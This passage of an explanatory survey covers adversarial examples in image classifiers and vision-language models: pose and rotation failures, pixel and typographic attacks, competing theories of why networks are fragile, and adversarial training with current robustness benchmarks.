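In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only the pose of objects, without the specially designed surface that the turtle needed. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects against a plain background. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were street items such as traffic lights. Inception v3 labelled 83.23% of the renderings correctly when the objects were in common positions. When the team rotated the objects randomly about all three axes and placed them at random positions and distances, the median object was labelled correctly in only 3.09% of poses.

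The network misclassified 97% of the poses, but an unknown share of these are not adversarial examples by the definition used here, because the object is not recognisable. Many of the random poses put the object far from the camera, and the correct answers clustered among the closer ones. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Still, the object is recognisable in many of the misclassified poses, including flipped-over vehicles, and the network also mislabelled real photographs of such poses that the team found online.

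A second experiment measured how far an object has to move before the network mislabels it. For each object, the team took 100 poses that the network had labelled correctly, then changed one parameter at a time to 100 random new values.

| Parameter changed | Smallest change that caused an error (median) | New values that caused an error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 10.31° | 69% |
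| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 8.02° | 83% |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 9.17° | 81% |
| Horizontal position | 2.0 pixels | 42% |
| Vertical position | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Distance from the camera | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture | 81% |

The middle column gives medians, first over starting poses and then over objects, so many objects failed after smaller movements than these. A hundred random angles also leave gaps of several degrees, so the test could have missed nearer failures. But the starting poses came from the random sample, not from typical photographs, so the network may already have been close to an error in many of them.

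Gradient search worked better here than in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Alcorn and colleagues tried to make the network give particular wrong labels, and random search succeeded in a median of 78% of attempts. A gradient search, which estimated gradients from small changes in pose, succeeded in 92%. But it had an advantage, because each run started from the best pose that a random search had found.

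The team also reports that 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 mislabelled with high confidence fooled AlexNet. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it sounds, because AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong and gave the same wrong label as Inception v3 only 10.1% of the time. The result for YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them and was trained on a different collection of photographs, is stronger evidence. It failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be expected to know.

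Retraining AlexNet on unusual poses of the 30 objects cut its error rate on them from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those 30 objects look like from odd angles, but little about how other objects in the same classes look from such angles.

Fixes for two-dimensional shifts and rotations are of limited use when a solid object turns, because the turn hides one side and reveals another. The network must already have learned what the new side looks like.

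### Models that answer questions about pictures

The networks of 2017 and 2018 picked one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It usually joins a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into numbers the language model can process. Many open models use an encoder from the CLIP family, which is trained to match pictures to captions. A one-pixel shift could change the output of OpenCLIP, which belongs to this family.

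*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested whether vision-language models change their answers when the picture is altered. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. These are small models, and the results may not carry over to the leading commercial ones. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench test, first with the original pictures and then with pictures altered in 133 ways. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 percentage points, so the pictures matter in this test.

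Plain rotation did fairly little harm. Saxena and colleagues list the five most damaging alterations for each model at each of three strengths, and rotation is never among them on MMBench. So a 5-degree rotation lowered no model's score by more than 2.8 points, and a 30-degree rotation lowered scores by at most 5.7 to 12.7 points, depending on the model. But they applied a single rotation to each picture and did not search for the worst angle. Their results are therefore comparable to the single random rotation and shift that lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network by about 13 points, not to the grid search that lowered it by 45.

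Other geometric changes did much more damage:

- **Enlarging.** Enlarging the picture by interpolation, by a factor of six at the strongest setting, cost between 26 and 34 points.
- **Bending.** The strongest elastic distortion, which bends the picture without aiming at any particular error, cost between 23 and 29.
- **Flipping.** Turning the picture upside down as a mirror image cost 10.3 points on average, and swapping left and right cost 6.9.

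By comparison, the strongest darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, although it visibly changes the picture far more than mild distortions do. The team suspects that distortion and resampling disrupt the patches that these encoders divide the picture into, but did not test this directly.

The figures for flips probably overstate the models' errors, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key, and a mirror image can change the right answer to a question about which side something is on. Flipping also makes any writing in the image harder to read.

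### Pixel attacks and misleading labels

Image encoders are as easy to fool with faint pixel changes as older classifiers were. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on a standard CLIP encoder with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, using photographs of everyday objects from Caltech256. The attack reduced the encoder's accuracy to 0%.

They then swapped in parts of FARE, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on attacked images. FARE's first layer alone raised accuracy under attack to 55.0%, and adding its first attention step raised it to 80.7%. The first layer lets through broad shapes and weakens fine detail, where faint attack patterns tend to lie.

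Complete vision-language models are also vulnerable. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used projected gradient descent to attack two open models that answer questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Both lost accuracy, but Llama, which was less accurate before the attack, lost less, particularly under larger changes to the images. Higher accuracy on unaltered images therefore did not predict resistance to attack.

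Someone can fool CLIP without any optimisation by sticking a label with the wrong word on an object. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so it probably learned to treat written words in a picture as a clue to the content. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested encoders on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels.

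Versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks did even worse than the ordinary ones, with an accuracy of 31.6%. They also did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier networks tended to misclassify, scoring 34.17%. Engstrom and colleagues had found a similar effect on MNIST, where training against pixel attacks made a network more sensitive to rotations and shifts.

### Saying how a picture was rotated

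Users can also ask a vision-language model how a picture has been rotated, a question that a classifier never gets. A model that can't answer has not necessarily been fooled by the rotation, because the output of a perfectly rotation-invariant network contains no information about the angle. Such a network could name every tilted horse correctly and still have to guess the angle.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked several leading models of the time this question. They showed the models 50 photographs, each in four orientations, and offered the four angles as possible answers. The angles are counter-clockwise, and the scores are for answers requested without step-by-step reasoning.

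| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

The three models average between 45% and 50% on sideways pictures. A model that detected that a picture was on its side, but picked the direction at random, would score 50%. The human scores are slightly inflated because the team discarded photographs that confused two or more of its three human judges.

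The models do have usable information about orientation. Niu and colleagues rotated each picture by four further known angles, asked GPT-4o about every version, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took a majority vote. This raised its accuracy on pictures rotated by 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

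Predicting the result of a rotation is another separate skill. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine small open models pictures of short strings that still read as text when turned upside down, as a 6 reads as a 9. The best model correctly read about 95% of the strings and about 96% of the turned versions when it saw them, but it correctly predicted the turned version from the original only 6.14% of the time. Models given the strings as typed text had the same difficulty, so the problem is not only visual.

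### Errors of perception in current leading models

The best recent evidence on the leading models of late 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Of these, 316 included pictures, which were not rotated or altered to fool the models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

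The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires four correct answers in a row to each variant. On the visual groups, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. On the mathematical and symbolic groups, the same models scored 98.3%, 97.5% and 83.3%. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose by 42.4 points on the mathematical groups but only 3.1 on the visual ones.

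One group of spatial questions is more closely related to adversarial examples. Fifteen of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers. The variants were meant to be equally hard, so a modest edit was enough to make most of the models fail. Unlike an adversarial change, such an edit may alter the correct answer.

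These error rates are not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses. In the real scenes of *FlowBench* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, while people correctly answered 87.2%. People did better than the base models on the simulated scenes. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

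## Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers do not agree on why faint pixel changes fool networks that do well on ordinary photographs. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that image space contains tiny pockets of misclassified images, too rare to turn up in a test set but so finely spread that one lies near every photograph. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that this does not explain why training would create such pockets. Later theories propose more specific causes.

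### Many small changes that add up

According to the linear theory of Goodfellow and colleagues, networks respond almost linearly to small changes because designers build them from parts, such as ReLU, that make training easy. Since images contain thousands of values, faint changes can add up, as in the linear example earlier.

The theory also explains why adversarial images fool networks that the attacker never used. If only the direction of the change matters, errors fill broad regions, and networks that have learned similar weights will share those errors. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored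 pattern, were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Quirks of individual training runs do not seem to cause adversarial examples, since twelve networks voting together still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits.

Tanay and Griffin dispute that having more pixels makes a classifier easier to fool. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, but it also contains more evidence for the correct class. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the digits, an attacker needed a change with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.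 Enlarging a digit adds no real detail, however, so a sharper photograph might still be easier to attack.

They also showed that linear behaviour is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing two classes on which a linear classifier has none. In both classes, the left half of the image is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the black half pale, which a person would notice.

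Another objection is that networks are not nearly linear. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more bends than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as refuting near-linearity, but a function with many slight bends can still be almost linear. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose almost linearly along such paths.

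### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples exist because the boundary between two classes can run very close to the images without causing errors on them. Photographs vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. If a classifier's boundary tilts along a direction in which images hardly vary, the tilt barely affects how ordinary images are classified. But an attacker can push an image across the boundary by moving it a short distance in that direction.

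In one example, the images have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the classes and 0.000001 in another direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of the images. The same change reduces the distance from a typical image to the boundary by a factor of about six, because that distance is proportional to the cosine of the tilt.

In Tanay and Griffin's tests with linear classifiers, overfitting caused strong tilting, and regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, reduced it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on attacked images also removes the tilt. The theory's weakness is that most of its evidence comes from linear classifiers. The adversarial digits that fool these classifiers have visible smudges, which Tanay and Griffin note look quite different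 from the faint patterns that fool deep networks.

### Errors near every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, start from two assumptions. The classifier makes at least a few errors, and the examples of a class are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. They prove that most examples must then lie close to an error, whatever classifier someone uses. For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

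Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, only about doubles the distance, to 4.75 / 22.4, or about 0.21.

This is because a point on such a sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500 in size. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole, but a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator.

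Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A simpler network, designed to suit the problem, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on only a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range, although its estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰.

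The result depends heavily on the assumption that data lie evenly on a sphere, and real images do not. Gilmer and colleagues checked the result on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away. The network could therefore have had the same error rate without being so fragile. Errors are avoidable even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, with or without an attack.

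### Useful but fragile features

A pattern can help a network classify new images even if small pixel changes easily disrupt it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many such patterns, too faint or strange for people to use. Because training rewards only accuracy, networks learn these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then fool the network by changing the patterns while leaving the visible features intact.

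For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as any number computed from the image, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1:

useful: average of y · f(x) is positive

robustly useful: average of the smallest y · f(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ, is still positive

A good classifier would rely on fragile features because they can make it more accurate. Suppose a shape feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A texture feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow independent bell curves, shape alone gives 84% accuracy, and the best combination of the two gives 98.7%. That combination weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which is 1 for shape and 40 for texture. A typical image of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and lowering its texture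 value by just over 0.125 makes the score negative.

As in Tanay and Griffin's theory, the images vary little in the direction the attacker uses. But here the classifier's sensitivity to that direction improves its accuracy and is not a result of overfitting.

#### Training on wrong labels

To test whether fragile features help on real images, Ilyas and colleagues took a training photograph, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat". They added the altered photograph, which still looked like a dog to a person, to a new training set with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

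In one version, the team chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same new label, for example labeling every dog as a cat. The table shows the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
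| Altered images, fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, a network that relied on visible shapes would do worse than guessing, because it would call ordinary dogs cats. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it learned something from the faint patterns that also holds for ordinary photographs.

In a companion experiment, the team rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way became fairly robust. When the team built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. This suggests that the fragility comes at least partly from the data.

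The theory also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs will find similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

#### The replies

The journal *Distill* published several responses. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version to these traces. Such traces cannot easily explain the result with fixed labels, because the robust features that remain in each picture point to the wrong class.

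*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong. Wallace regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors, in which one network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned and another network learns from them. The new network can't simply be copying the old one's weights, since other designs also learned from ResNet-50's altered images. But Wallace's result makes the high accuracy in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues less surprising, and weaker as evidence about adversarial patterns in particular.

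Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. An attacker can flip the sum by changing its useless part. Ilyas and colleagues answer that features of this kind would not have let the new networks do well on ordinary photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that do not fool other networks. A new network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them, so useful features cannot explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) puts adversarial examples that do not directly use fragile features in a separate class, "adversarial bugs".

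### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data, while Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues look at how a network stores what it has learned, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other. If the layer has to represent more than 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

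When directions overlap, one feature affects the reading of another:

reading of feature j = its own strength + sum over other features i of (strength of i × overlap of i and j)

Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so their overlaps usually add little to the reading for any other feature. An attacker can add much more by activating many features at once. If 20 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", even though nothing in the picture resembles a cat.

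Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the largest total, so they could compute the correct label after any change. Attacks succeeded when the network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct answer.

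The attacks also matched the direction the team had calculated from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main toy network is linear. The calculated direction is therefore just the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack would follow that gradient with or without superposition.

The arrangement of the features determined how well attacks transferred. When the input values were independent, networks from different training runs arranged their features differently, and attacks on one network fooled a second network 5% of the time. When the input values were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

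For real photographs, the team narrowed the last layer of a vision transformer and compared how the attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target with the changes predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions in their last layer and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes probably explains little of their weakness. Overlap could still matter, though, because strong regularisation can reduce the number of dimensions a network uses, and features in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

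### Class regions that spread through image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including those that look like static. They argue that the region these images occupy extends in nearly every direction of image space, and that a region with so many dimensions passes close to almost any point. On their account, a photograph of a dog is therefore close to the region for "truck".

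To sample a region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. They then measure how the samples vary, using the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the samples' main directions:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the result is 10. The result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the real photographs in each class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP's regions were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

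A simplified model shows how dimension affects distance. If the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the average squared distance to it from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)², with the second term counted only when √(d/6) is greater than R

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. When d rises from 10 to 3,060, the first term falls from about 510 to 2. In the team's simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a change of 8/255 per pixel has a length of at most 1.74. The model gives the right trend, but its distances are too large to explain why such small changes work.

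Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random noise was further from those regions. The regions in the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions by the first measure. For a few of these networks' classes, whose regions had roughly 80 to 140 dimensions, some samples looked recognisably like horses, dogs or deer.

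The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the fragility. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, and training against attacks may change both dimension and fragility. The measured dimension may also partly reflect the fragility it was meant to explain. Each search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stops once the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the samples barely move from the noise, and the measured dimension comes out near the maximum.

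### What people notice

If adversarial patterns contain something useful, human vision might respond to them slightly too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) changed the pixels of photographs by up to 32/255 each to fool ten networks at once. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same pattern added upside down, so lower image quality alone does not explain the extra mistakes.

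In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a picture, altered towards different classes. They asked, for instance, which version looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. The pixel changes were as small as 2/255, and people could look for as long as they liked. People picked the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

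These results fit the theory of fragile features best, since meaningless quirks of a network should not influence people. But the effects are small. People leaned towards one of two pictures when forced to choose, which is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat. The larger changes may also have added faint but visible traces of the other class.

### Do the theories predict errors under rotation?

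All these theories were developed to explain pixel attacks, and most do little to explain why a tilted picture fools a network. The linear theory fits rotations poorly. A linear classifier can fail on a tilted picture because the content no longer lines up with its weights, but this is a large loss of evidence rather than a build-up of tiny changes. If the score changed almost linearly with the angle, following the gradient would also find harmful rotations easily, and in Engstrom and colleagues' tests it did not. Goodfellow and colleagues mention fooling networks by "rotating x", but they mean turning the list of pixel values towards the gradient, not turning the picture itself.

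Tilted boundaries, Gilmer and colleagues' geometry and large class regions all place errors close to a photograph, but those errors need not be rotated or shifted copies of it. The rotated and shifted copies of a CIFAR-10 image depend on only three numbers, so they form a three-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and that surface may miss the nearby errors completely. Errors under rotation are also common, since a single random rotation and shift often causes one. Superposition might contribute if tilted pictures activate unusual combinations of features, but Stevinson and colleagues did not test this.

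The theory of fragile features covers rotations most naturally, because its definition works for any set of allowed changes. For example, a network might use long horizontal edges as evidence for a ship. These edges would be useful in upright photographs and might survive faint noise, but they would not survive a 30-degree tilt. This would explain why robustness to pixel attacks does not carry over to rotations.

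Still, the fragile-features explanation describes errors on rotated and shifted images more than it predicts them. Unless someone can identify the features a network uses, any error on a tilted picture can be attributed to a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues ran their experiments only with small pixel changes. Their method needs particular wrong labels, which an attacker who can choose only a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift would struggle to produce. Subsampling inside the network and a lack of tilted training photographs are more specific explanations for errors under shifts and rotations.

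### Telling the theories apart

Many of these theories can be true together. A network may learn fragile features because they are useful, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly. As a result, its class regions may spread through image space. Tanay and Griffin's theory allows for both useful and useless tilting, which roughly matches the later distinction between features and bugs.

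The superposition and fragile-feature theories make different predictions about one experiment. Suppose someone trained a network on ordinary photographs and gave every feature its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Small pixel changes should mostly stop fooling the network if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They should work about as well as they do on other networks if the main cause is fragile features, because those patterns are still in the photographs and still improve accuracy.

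Ilyas and colleagues came close to the reverse experiment when they rebuilt the training images but kept ordinary training. The resulting gain in robustness supports the fragile-features explanation, but it could also arise because a network trained on images with fewer features has fewer to fit into the same space. A proper version of the experiment would need a reliable way to find the features in a network's intermediate layers, which Stevinson and colleagues mostly leave to future work.

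A good test of Salvatore and colleagues' theory would be to train a network to have class regions of lower dimension without showing it any attacked images. If the network became more robust, that would suggest that lower dimension causes robustness. If it stayed as easy to fool, that would suggest that the low dimension of robust networks is a side effect of how people train them.

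## Training networks to resist attacks

The most widely used defence against adversarial examples is to train on them, which is called adversarial training. Kanbak et al. trace the idea to Szegedy et al., who used it to improve accuracy, and to Goodfellow et al., who showed that it could also make networks harder to fool. Mądry et al. then formulated the version that most later work follows.

### A minimum over a maximum

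Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the largest loss that any allowed change could cause:

minimise over the weights: average over training images of [largest loss(x′, y) for any x′ in S(x)]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and PGD gives an approximate answer to it. With Mądry and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

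```
given: the current weights and a small batch of labelled images

for each image x with label y in the batch:
    x′ = the result of 7 PGD steps on x, from a random starting point

G = gradient of the average loss on the images x′, with respect to the weights
new weights = old weights − learning rate · G
```

The loop changes the pixels while the weights stay fixed, and the last two lines then update the weights using the altered photograph. The next time the same photograph comes up, the weights are different, so the attack starts again from a new random point.

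The last step treats the worst version of the image as fixed, although changing the weights may change which version is worst. Danskin's theorem shows why this is usually harmless. Suppose an image has only two allowed versions, with losses of 2.0 and 1.5. After a small enough change to the weights, the first version still has the larger loss, so reducing its loss also reduces the maximum. The theorem extends this to infinitely many versions, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

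The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces. They had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. The network also has to be large enough, because its decision boundary must go around a whole box of images rather than a single point. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, although they were accurate when trained in the ordinary way.

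With a large enough network, the method worked well on MNIST. The trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts and a limit of 0.3 per pixel. FGSM alone had reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, the trained network's accuracy under PGD was 45.8%, a result Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

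### Why random changes are not enough

Training on randomly altered images, known as data augmentation, is much cheaper. It replaces the largest loss in the formula with an average:

minimise over the weights: average over training images of [average loss(x′, y) for random x′ in S(x)]

A low average error can hide a bad worst case. If a network misclassifies each image under 1% of the allowed changes, its accuracy is 99% on randomly changed images but its robust accuracy is zero. The gap is especially wide for pixel changes, because the effects of random ones largely cancel out, as in the earlier linear example. Random noise would almost never show the network changes like those an attacker would choose.

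Random rotations and shifts are closer to the worst case because they depend on only three numbers, but a gap remains. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted images. It classified 90.92% of test images correctly after one random transformation, but only 58.90% when the grid search chose the transformation.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on them, while the same design scored 95.2% after ordinary training.

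The theory of fragile features may explain why robust classifiers are less accurate even when nobody is attacking. In the earlier example, adding texture to shape raised accuracy from 84% to 98.7%, but an attacker could easily alter the texture. A robust classifier therefore has to give up most of the gain from texture.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors into two parts:

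robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attacker can push across the boundary. Mądry and colleagues' network had a natural error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under PGD, so its boundary error was at least about 41.5%.

This split led Zhang and colleagues to a training method called TRADES, which minimises

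loss(x, y) + β × (largest difference between the network's outputs for x and for any x′ in S(x))

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack. A larger β makes the network more robust but usually less accurate. TRADES won a 2018 adversarial robustness competition that drew about 2,000 submissions, and it became a common choice for training later networks.

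### The current standings

*VanillaBench* compares the 186 defended networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network on each of RobustBench's four tests. One test uses CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The last column shows how much accuracy defended networks lose on average compared with ordinary networks of the same design.

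| Test | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

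On the first CIFAR-10 test, the record has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%. But the most robust network still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered photographs, about thirteen times the best ordinary network's 0.5%. Progress may have slowed, since *VanillaBench* reports that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

Comparing a defended network with the best ordinary one overstates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs and sometimes more training data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but only 90 of the 186 networks have an exact match. Only one of those 90 was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* takes its accuracies for ordinary ImageNet networks from the original training recipes. Newer recipes give higher accuracy, so the true loss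 on ImageNet may be larger.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest drop on the first CIFAR-10 test, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary network.

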